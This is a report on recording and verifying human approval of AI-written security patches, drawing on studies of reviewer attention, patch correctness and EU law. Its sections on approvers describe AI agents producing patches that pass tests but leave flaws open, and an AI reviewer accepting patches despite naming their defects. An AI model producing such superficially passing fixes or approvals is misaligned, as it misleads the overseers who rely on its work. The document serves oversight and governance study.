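A governance platform could show that the shop's head of engineering allowed the patching agent to work on the refund service from March, on condition that a person approves every deployment. This record is useful, particularly where the shop relies on standing authorisation, but it does not show how many patches the agent later deploys or whether a person approves each deployment.

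### What each tool can answer

The table describes typical setups. Products differ, and a determined administrator can add fields to most of them.

| Tool (and its unit) | Who approved? | What did they see? | Which exact change? | Under what authority? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner or tracker (a weakness) | Dismissals only | No | No | No | Whether the weakness is gone |
| SSVC (a priority) | No | The factors behind the priority | No | No | No |
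| VEX (a flaw in a product) | Author of the statement only | No | Sometimes a fixed version | No | A status such as "fixed" |
| Change ticket (a change) | Yes | Any attachments | Often just a description | Usually, through the approval route | Yes, in brief |
| Code review (a code change) | Yes, for the code | The changed lines were available | Yes, by hash | Partly, through merge permissions | The merge only |
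| Build provenance (a built file) | No | No | Yes, source and file | Partly, through signing keys | The build only |
| Central log (an event) | If the approval system sends its events | No | Only if the event includes a hash | Rarely | Yes |
| Agent trace (a run) | Confirmations only | Sometimes the agent's message | Yes, if it keeps tool inputs | No | What the tools returned |
| AI governance platform (a model or use case) | Yes, for the use case | Assessments of the use case | No | Yes, for the use case | Sometimes incidents |

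Together, change tickets and code review cover most of the questions. The column on what the approver saw has the most gaps, since even the better entries record only what was available to her, not what was displayed on her screen.

### Attempts to join the records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log that records both technical events and human decisions, from a language model's training to its operation. It has three types of entry for human decisions. An approval permits something, such as deploying a version of a model. A risk waiver allows a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a person's statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries includes the decision's owner, the reason, the scope, any conditions and references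 to supporting documents.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was running, how the bank had configured it and who had approved the release, but this information is scattered across deployment logs, configuration files and emails. With the audit trail, they could search by model and deployment and read the events in order. They would still have to interview staff to find out why the chatbot gave that advice, because the trail doesn't record causes.

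The proposal also covers repairs. When someone raises a concern about a model, the trail should record who triaged it, what evidence they used and whether they chose a patch, a rollback or something else. A new deployment should then link to a reason, an updated evaluation and an explicit approval. This closely resembles the path from vulnerability finding to fix, except that the AI system is what's being repaired.

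Every event has the same core set of required fields, including the actor, the type of event and identifiers for a model, a dataset and a deployment. Adler's approval of d902 fits these fields poorly because it involves two models, one that found the flaw and one that wrote the patch, and she is deploying neither. The core set has no field for a finding or a patch, so both would go into a general "details" field, where one team might enter a hash and another a sentence.

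Ojewale and colleagues allow extensions, called profiles, that add required fields and rules for a particular sector. Their example is a rule that an approval must come before any completed deployment. A profile for vulnerability fixes could require the finding's number, the patch's hash and the target systems, and the design would then meet most of the shop's needs.

They also built a small open-source version in Python to show that companies could add such logging to existing tools with little extra code. A command-line tool asks for the owner and the reason, then writes the decision to the same log as the technical events. This is convenient for a risk manager who doesn't write code, but typing a name at a prompt does not itself grant authorisation.

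Some commercial products start from the fix instead. *Prepare your pipeline for AI-discovered zero-days* (2026), from the code-hosting company GitLab, describes an agent that proposes each fix, with a confidence score, in a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request). The merge request records which policy applied, which scans ran, what they found and who approved the fix. AI-written and human-written code go through the same process.

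GitLab describes an invented emergency in which a security engineer starts a campaign to fix a vulnerable package across many projects and tightens the rules so that the security team must approve every fix. An AI agent's first patch fails a test, but its second passes. Developers and security staff review the changes before the merge. An auditor later receives the scan results, policies, approvers and merge times for every project.

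According to GitLab, one record links the scan, the policy, the exact code and the approver. That record covers more of the table's questions than any single row does. It naturally ends at the merge, so a company would still need to connect it to the machines that received the fix and to a later recheck. GitLab sells the product, and its example describes how the product should work, without measurements from customers.

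Atlassian's *The engineering leader's guide to AI-powered vulnerability resolution* promotes Jira, the company's ticketing system, as the "system of record" for fixing vulnerabilities. It recommends combining AI-written fixes with human approval. Atlassian also says it resolves 52% of vulnerabilities automatically and has halved the time issues take. "Automatically" could mean that an agent wrote a patch which an engineer then read and merged, or that nobody read the patch, and an oversight record needs to distinguish between the two.

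FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires cloud providers to explain, for each applicable FedRAMP rule, how they follow it or why they don't. If a provider doesn't follow a rule, a senior official must accept the reason. The record has some of the features of a good risk acceptance, but each explanation covers a whole rule, which may apply to thousands of fixes.

### The draft logging standards

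Two unfinished standards cover AI logging. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. prEN 18229-1, a European draft, supports the record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one adapts it to the Act.

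The international draft is further along. Countries voted until 10 February 2026 on an earlier version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Zhao and colleagues report that the final draft has been at stage 50.20, the start of ISO's eight-week final ballot, since 28 August. They found the European draft listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for public comment in May, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. It could be published sooner under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive comment stage and holds the comments over for the next version. Whether this draft will take that route isn't settled. The first standard to gain formal status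 under the Act covers quality management, not logging, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The European standard, still in draft, probably won't require a record of who authorised a software fix. For the purposes of the Act, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an AI system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can check that it stayed within its intended purpose. CEN's examples of events are changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality. The only heading in the draft's table of contents about people who carry out a review is in the part on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

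The draft also concentrates on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It counts property damage only where it can lead to one of those harms, so the theft of a £200 refund might well fall outside its scope. It treats a weakness in the AI system as a hazard only if the weakness is a source of such harm.

The draft's definition of "integrity" could easily mislead an auditor. It follows an existing security standard in taking the term to mean accuracy and completeness, whereas a hash chain protects integrity only in the narrower, cryptographic sense. Anyone who promises "log integrity" in a contract should specify which meaning applies.

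### Does good change management already suffice?

NIST's own text supports the argument that a company with proper change-management procedures already has everything it needs. Its discussion of CM-3, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, explicitly includes changes that remediate vulnerabilities. The flaw remediation control, as set out in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity*, requires organisations to test updates for side effects before installing them and to make flaw remediation part of their change process.

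She could add that it makes little difference who wrote a patch, because a careless one by a tired engineer needs the same tests and approval as one by an agent. Standard changes already provide a way to handle large volumes. A second record would take time and might contradict the first. If the ticket shows an approval at 12:40 and a new "AI oversight" system shows one at 12:55, somebody investigating an outage also has to explain the discrepancy.

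Much of this is right, but change management starts with a proposed change, and some of the most important decisions about findings lead to no change. Hale's decision to leave cluster C vulnerable until Friday would need no change ticket, except perhaps for the lower refund limit. An analyst's decision to reject a finding as a false positive wouldn't need one either. A company that looks only at its change records therefore can't tell whether someone chose to leave a flaw unfixed or everyone forgot about it.

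The controls also let each organisation decide which types of change fall under CM-3, and it could decide that routine security patches don't. The category of standard changes is similarly open to interpretation. An update to a familiar library fits it well, but a patch that an agent has just written for a refund service is new code, even if it sounds routine in the ticket.

Change management has also traditionally relied on people being available to answer questions. If a ticket is vague, an investigator can ask the engineer who requested the change what she meant and what she told the approver. An agent's answer is much weaker evidence, as with the PocketOS "confession", so a vague ticket is a bigger problem when an agent requested the change.

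Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments of agents reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and leave it open to challenge afterwards. This gives some reason to doubt that current practice is good enough. Their review covers agents of all kinds, so it doesn't show how well companies with mature change management handle patches.

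The change manager is right that a company like hers doesn't need another system. Such a company should add the missing fields to its existing tickets and handle risk acceptances and rejected findings the same way as changes. But her objection assumes good change management, which a company doesn't have if its tickets record only "security update, approved".

### Joining the records a company already has

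For many of the gaps, a shared identifier is enough. The shop could follow d902 through its existing tools with these links:

- The pull request and the change ticket both contain the finding's number.
- The code review contains the commit's hash.
- The build provenance connects that commit to the hash of the built file.
- The deployment log contains the built file's hash, the servers and the change ticket's number.
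- The recheck goes back into the tracker under the original finding's number.

A patch's changed lines, commit and built file all have different hashes, and some merge methods create a new commit with another hash. If Adler's grant names the commit but the deployment system checks the built file, a valid approval will fail to match. The shop should choose which hash the grant contains and keep the provenance that connects it to the others.

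The links also have to allow for a patch that closes several findings and a finding that needs patches in several services. If a patch closes three findings but its ticket has room for only one finding number, the other two will look as though nobody dealt with them.

A shared number is harder to arrange between companies because neither wants to open its logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers, which give an entry's location and number and a few harmless details, such as hashes. A software supplier could use one to tell a customer that a named version had passed the supplier's internal approval. An auditor with the right access could later check the log entry it points to.

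A shared identifier cannot recover information that nobody kept. The model version behind a finding may exist only in an agent trace that the company deletes after 30 days, and the rule that gave Adler her authority may exist only in this year's staff permissions. Both are easy to copy into the ticket when she approves.

Existing tools do not normally keep the page on which the approver made the decision, though a code host can reproduce the changed lines and a ticket can hold the test results as attachments. The system that asks for approval could save that page and put its hash in the grant. For an approval through a phone notification, the system needs to save and hash the notification's text, since those few lines may be all the approver saw.

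## Whether a recorded approval shows that a person judged

Neither a grant nor a saved copy of the approval page proves that Ruth Adler read the patch. She could have studied every line or approved it while talking to a colleague, and the record would be the same. An outsider can, however, find out how often people in her position notice a bad fix. Researchers measure this by planting errors and counting how many the approvers catch.

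Psychologists were already studying automation bias in the 1990s. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises their findings. People fail to act because a machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Newer experiments test for the same bias in coding and security work.

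### How often approvers notice an error

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful user approves 97. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. They may read plans more closely than routine commands, or they may just have stronger opinions about plans.

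Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

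The testers had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and they knew they were in a study. An engineer on call for the payment system would probably look harder. Approving one command is also a smaller and more frequent decision than approving a patch for deployment, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of bad patches Adler would catch. The decline within sessions is more worrying, although testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default.

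*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft in which 167 outside security analysts, whose job is to judge alerts, sorted reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked without AI, and another saw an AI agent's verdict on each email with a short reason. Bono prepared false verdicts for two of each analyst's 25 emails, so that the agent appeared to clear one malicious email and flag one harmless email.

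Of the analysts who saw the false all-clear, 46% missed the malicious email, compared with 17% of those working without AI. The first group made this mistake even though Bono had told them that about one in 20 all-clears would be wrong. The false alarm had no significant effect. Of the analysts who saw it, 54% wrongly called the harmless email malicious, compared with 48% of those who didn't.

Microsoft was testing its own product, and Bono made up the errors because the agent had made none on these emails. The agent's queue also put cleared emails last, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a difference of 29 percentage points among professionals is large enough to take seriously. If it carries over to software flaws, the riskiest entries in an oversight record may be those where an analyst agreed with an agent that a finding was harmless.

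Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. These figures are self-reported. The paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and labelling a revision as AI-written made no statistically supported difference. Marking a patch "AI-generated" may therefore do little to make an approver more careful.

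### What happens when the volume grows

The best field data come from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

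The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which looks like a fixed amount of attention spread over more work. A silent approval may still be sensible for a small, clean change.

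Quality didn't obviously fall at the company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be reversals of earlier work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a separate comparison of merged pull requests, also found no association between agents' contributions and a higher risk of bugs.

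This is evidence against alarm, but both measures work best for faults that someone notices. A change that omits a permission check doesn't cause a crash, so nobody reverts it until someone finds the omission. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects and incidents.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to work harder. At the same company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. Elsewhere, AI-written code may get no human review. Among agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone had reviewed 57.6%, people alone had reviewed 8.1%, and both had reviewed the rest. Some maintainers read changes without recording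 a review, so the true human share may be higher.

### Errors that tests miss

Automated checks miss many errors, so it matters whether approvers pay attention. Human checking is useful from the findings stage, where Anthropic's reviewers rejected about 6% of those they checked. Each rejected finding would otherwise have taken up a maintainer's time.

SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes what happens when too many weak reports get through. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports, partly to reduce the work of checking poor ones. In OpenSC, a smart card library, a developer proposed replacing a function partly because it kept attracting automated complaints. Such a change takes review time and may not make anyone safer. SRLabs sells code audits, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The paper also gives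 no rate of invalid findings.

Patches can be wrong in ways that are harder to see. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should bundle a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but in one case it used the wrong limit and left them separate. Another part of mruby, which was written to handle a list, read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. The developers corrected the limit, while an AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed. The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still trigger the flaw, and some valid inputs silently gave wrong results.

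Shen and colleagues built 213 patching tasks around flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes. The three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When their patches were tested with further inputs designed to trigger the same flaw, the success rate fell to between 75% and 82%, and to about half once the tests also checked that the program still behaved correctly. These tasks are harder than average by design, so the last figure doesn't mean half of all AI patches are bad.

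Results from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and patch flaws, are similar. *SoK* (2026) reports a manual review of patches that had passed every automatic check. The review found faults in 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from another system. One faulty patch made an image decoder produce the wrong colours at the edges. Some of the competition's own systems did better, with about 80% or more of their patches correct. The more accurate ones tended to use several crash inputs or extra testing after the patch.

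The quality of the existing tests may explain much of the variation. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 plausible patches were correct for flaws the testers intended the system to find. For unintended flaws, only 4 of 14 were correct, which the paper attributes to a lack of tests for normal behaviour. A company with thorough tests can therefore rely on them more, and should probably have its reviewers focus on code with few tests.

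1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the lowest success rates. It analysed 6,080 patches that two AI models wrote for six recent vulnerabilities that needed complicated fixes. Of these patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the software behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Accurate information about the flaw raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, while wrong information about its cause or remedy lowered it to 15%. Checking a finding properly therefore also improves the patch. 1Password used default settings and cost limits, which critics told the company may have held the models back.

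Better tests help, but they also have errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a project that strengthened the tests in a coding benchmark and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. The project first had to revise or remove its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to one particular solution and could have rejected good fixes.

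Human judgement is also noisy. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to open-source projects without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. Some objections were about style rather than errors. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. The study covers ordinary bugs and models from 2024 and 2025, but the 68% figure is a reason not to assume that any single approval or refusal is correct.

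### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green's objection goes further than saying that people make mistakes. He reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and argued as follows:

1. The policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's errors, correct its biases and allow for individual circumstances.
2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and don't improve much when they get explanations or training.
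3. The promise of human oversight still reassures the public and officials, so agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.
4. When something goes wrong, blame falls on the person at the screen, while the managers and suppliers who chose the system escape it.

Green concludes that these policies legitimise flawed systems. His example for the fourth step is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

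The second premise can be challenged for software, because an engineer can run a patch, attack it and read the code, while a judge can't check a prediction about a defendant before ruling. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed the tests. But the Microsoft and Anthropic experiments support Green, in settings much closer to this one than a courtroom is. Green concedes that design can help, for instance by asking people for their own judgement before showing them the algorithm's answer.

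The third premise depends on what readers take an approval to mean. An insurer that sees "human approved" on 200 patches a day may well feel safer than it should. This would be less likely if the record also showed how long each review took and how often the same reviewers catch planted errors.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight is effective when the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Adler would meet these conditions if she could stop the patch, had the information to assess it, wasn't too tired to think, and wanted to catch errors more than she wanted to clear the queue. An oversight record can provide evidence about the first two conditions, some evidence about the third if it shows her workload, and very little about the fourth.

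Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing beforehand, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that case for public approval. He doesn't want algorithms to run without people. Public approval makes little sense for a refund service, but the rest of his proposal applies well. Before a company lets an agent patch live systems, it should test its reviewers as well as the agent.

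### The cost of waiting

If a company's agents produce 200 fixes a day and a person takes 15 minutes to review each one, the reviews take 50 hours a day. The 15-minute assumption is reasonable, since *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites 16 minutes per patch. Leano (2026), in *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach*, says that the security company's customers often need less than 30 minutes of human time per fix, including checks after installation. At 30 minutes per fix, the total would be 100 hours a day.

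Reviewing 200 fixes a day at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. If a reviewer can read code carefully for five hours a day, that work needs ten people. A company with three reviewers could review 60 fixes properly and let the queue grow by 140 a day, or it could give each fix four and a half minutes. The approvals would look much the same in a log whether reviewers spent 15 minutes on each fix or less than five.

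The queue is dangerous because attackers can exploit a flaw while its fix waits. They can use AI too, and a model that can turn a flaw into a working exploit, as Mythos Preview did with wolfSSL, leaves defenders less time. This is a serious argument for installing fixes at once, especially when attackers already know about the flaw.

A bad fix can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Releasing a patch early also doesn't help if it leaves the flaw open.

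As a rough comparison of the two risks, suppose a fix has a 5% chance of causing an outage as harmful as a successful attack, and review catches half of these bad fixes but delays every fix by five hours. Review then prevents an outage for 2.5% of fixes. The delay does more harm than review prevents only if the chance of a successful attack is above 0.5% an hour, or about 12% a day. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad fixes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the break-even point drops to about 3% a day.

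The 5% and the five hours are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out reviewers' pay and assumes that every fix closes the flaw. Whatever the inputs, inattentive review is worse than attentive review, because it delays the fix just as long and prevents fewer outages. Most flaws in internal tools probably fall well below either threshold. A flaw that attackers are already using on a public website may be above both. In that case, the company should install the fix or block access first and review immediately afterwards, under its emergency rules.

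Reading the patch may also be a small part of the delay. Shen and colleagues cite a Google Project Zero finding that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021. Fifteen minutes of review adds very little to that. But as agents write patches faster, the wait for a reviewer will make up more of the total.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Standing authorisation* for reversible fixes saves the most time, and two of the experiments tested something similar. Anthropic's automated check applies rules to each command and far outperformed the testers. Bono examined a process in which analysts review only the emails that the agent flags. These analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working without AI. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent, the share of malicious emails the analysts found didn't differ significantly from the control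 group's. But nobody reviews the emails that the agent doesn't flag, so any malicious ones it misses go undetected.

Neither experiment involved patches, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its data also show that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A company that approves changes in advance should therefore have someone other than the busy engineer write the conditions, and should call a change reversible only after a person has tried the rollback.

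In *sampled review*, people check a random selection of the fixes that went in under standing authorisation. None of these studies tested it. It is mainly useful for estimating how often the rule lets bad fixes through, since it can't stop a fix that is already live. It also finds bad fixes slowly. If one fix in 20 is bad and reviewers catch half of the bad ones they read, checking eight fixes a day will find about one bad fix a week.

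Even with a second reviewer, most errors can get through if both reviewers are inattentive. If their lapses are unrelated, two people who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%, and two who each catch half would catch 75%. These figures are calculated, not taken from trials. A second reviewer who assumes that the first was careful may add almost nothing.

The second reviewer could be an AI model, but then the company has to decide in advance how to handle its warnings. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), the Claude model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches on its high-effort setting, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. A sensible rule would hold any patch with a named defect until a person has dealt with the defect, even if the model accepts the patch.

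*Recorded reasons* might make approvers think before they click. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests prompting developers to justify a decision before they accept AI-written code. The evidence Green cites is for a related technique, in which people commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's. Adler could do this by writing one line on what a correct fix should change before opening the agent's patch. Green lists written justification itself among the measures that still need evaluation, and the version he describes applies only when someone overrides the algorithm. That could discourage people from disagreeing by making it more work than agreeing, so approvals should require reasons as well.

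Leano describes a cruder method, in which Xint deliberately offers no button for creating a pull request. An engineer has to copy the patch across by hand, and the company hopes the engineer will read it while doing so. Leano reports no test of whether engineers actually read the patch.

*Seeded errors* are deliberately faulty patches that a company secretly adds to its own review queue. The experiments by Anthropic and Bono show that seeded errors can measure reviewers' attention, but they don't show whether regular use makes reviewers more careful. The deployment system must refuse these patches even if somebody approves them. Reviewers should know that the company plants them, but not when.

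The company with three reviewers could combine several of these. Suppose that 160 of its 200 daily fixes qualify for standing authorisation:

| Daily work | Fixes | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Individual review of fixes that don't qualify | 40 | 10 |
| Second review of the riskiest of those | 8 | 2 |
| Random sample of fixes under standing authorisation | 8 | 2 |
| Seeded errors | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 15 |

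The total fits the 15 hours that the reviewers have, but it depends on 160 fixes qualifying. A company whose fixes mostly touch payments or customer data may find that far fewer do.

Four seeded errors a day come to about 80 in a month of 20 working days. If the team catches 40 of them, its true catch rate is probably within about 11 percentage points of 50%. The company can put the team's catch rate, rather than each person's, next to the month's approvals in the oversight record. A reader could then tell how reliable the team's approvals usually are, but not whether Adler read patch d902.

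## What laws and supervisors require

No law in the EU, the UK, the US or Canada seems to explicitly require companies to keep the oversight record, but several laws already require parts of it, and bank supervisors have started asking about others. These demands differ in force. A regulation binds the companies it covers, and they can be fined for breaking it. A supervisory expectation is what a regulator's examiners look for in practice, whether or not a rule states it, and a bank that ignores one can expect criticism and closer inspection. Guidance is advice, although a supervisor may later adopt it and a court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

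The demands also differ in content, since a rule can require a log of events, a human decision, or a record that links the two. Without such a link, the refund shop could log every deployment and have Ruth Adler approve every patch, but still be unable to show which approval covered d902.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to override or stop them. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so a log could comply without naming who approved an action.

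The EU AI Act links human oversight to logging for remote biometric identification, such as face matching. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who checked the result. The Act has no equivalent requirement for software changes.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules when technical standards and national authorities were running late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Giving an agent a new underlying model every few months might well count as a significant design change,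 but the regulation doesn't address this case.

Most vulnerability tools probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* lists the sectors covered as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that patches a refund service isn't on that list. One that patches a power company's control software comes closer, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines of May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A water company's agent that patches servers and also adjusts pump settings would have a weaker claim to the exclusion,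 because it isn't intended solely for cybersecurity.

The rules are less clear for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, which have their own EU safety laws. *High risk AI system guidance published* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines identify AI used for cybersecurity in these products as potentially in scope, provided the product needs an outside safety assessment. A patching agent built into a hospital's infusion pump might therefore be high-risk, but the same agent would not be if it worked on the hospital's payroll system.

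The July regulation then changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the recitals, automation or service efficiency alone doesn't count as a safety purpose, which helps a manufacturer argue that a patching agent is outside the definition. The pump's agent could still qualify, because a bad patch could stop the pump. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) predate this change and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

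### Change control under DORA and NIS2

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires more of an EU bank than the AI Act would. It has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to ensure that all changes to their computer systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". This covers patches written by engineers or by AI agents.

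Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds the detail, and much of it matches the oversight record:

- The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or implement it.
- After an emergency change, the firm must document, reassess and approve what it did.
- The firm must record the weaknesses it detects in its systems and monitor their resolution.
- Its logs must cover change management, and it must protect them against tampering.
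- It must keep an inventory of the residual risks it has accepted, with reasons, and review them at least once a year.

A bank that does all this has most of the entries in the refund shop's table, but the rules don't require it to link them. The weakness could be recorded in a scanner, the approval in a ticket and the installation in a log, with no shared number and no hash of the approved code. A strict supervisor might object that such changes aren't "controlled", but the bank could reply that it had recorded and approved every one. DORA requires management to approve the change process but doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change, which leaves room for standing authorisation.

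NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers far more of the economy than DORA, including energy, transport and health. It takes effect through national laws. Its Article 21 requires companies to handle vulnerabilities but doesn't describe a record. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 is more specific but covers only certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. These businesses must document changes and, depending on the risk, test and assess them before they go live. Unlike DORA, the regulation doesn't explicitly require approval of changes.

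The law is more useful on flaws that a company leaves unpatched. A covered company may decline to install a security patch if the drawbacks outweigh the benefit, but it must document and justify that decision. If the refund shop ran a large marketplace for other sellers, the law could require it to do so for Martin Hale's decision to leave cluster C vulnerable until Friday.

### Product security and product liability

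The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that its first obligations took effect in June and September 2026. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning about it, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. From 11 December 2027, they must also document the vulnerabilities in their products and fix them without delay. Open-source projects outside any commercial activity don't have these duties.

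Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an AI finding alone doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, because the duty to report depends on reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw. Once somebody has, an oversight record would help to establish when the manufacturer found out. The Act doesn't require the manufacturer to name whoever approved the update, and it doesn't fill the gaps in the AI Act. For a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity article, but not its requirements for logs or human oversight.

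The new Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a different reason to keep records. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer can also be liable for not supplying a security update the product needed to stay safe.

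The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it would apply to the infusion pump but not to a stolen refund, a purely financial loss. It doesn't require anyone to create a record, since a manufacturer can disclose only the evidence it has. But a court may presume a defect if the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer with no record of its fixes would have little evidence to rebut that presumption.

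The two laws also set different time limits. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months. A claimant can bring a product liability claim up to ten years after the product went on the market, or up to 25 years if an injury took a long time to show. A company that keeps its logs only for the legal minimum may therefore have deleted the evidence it needs.

### What bank supervisors are asking

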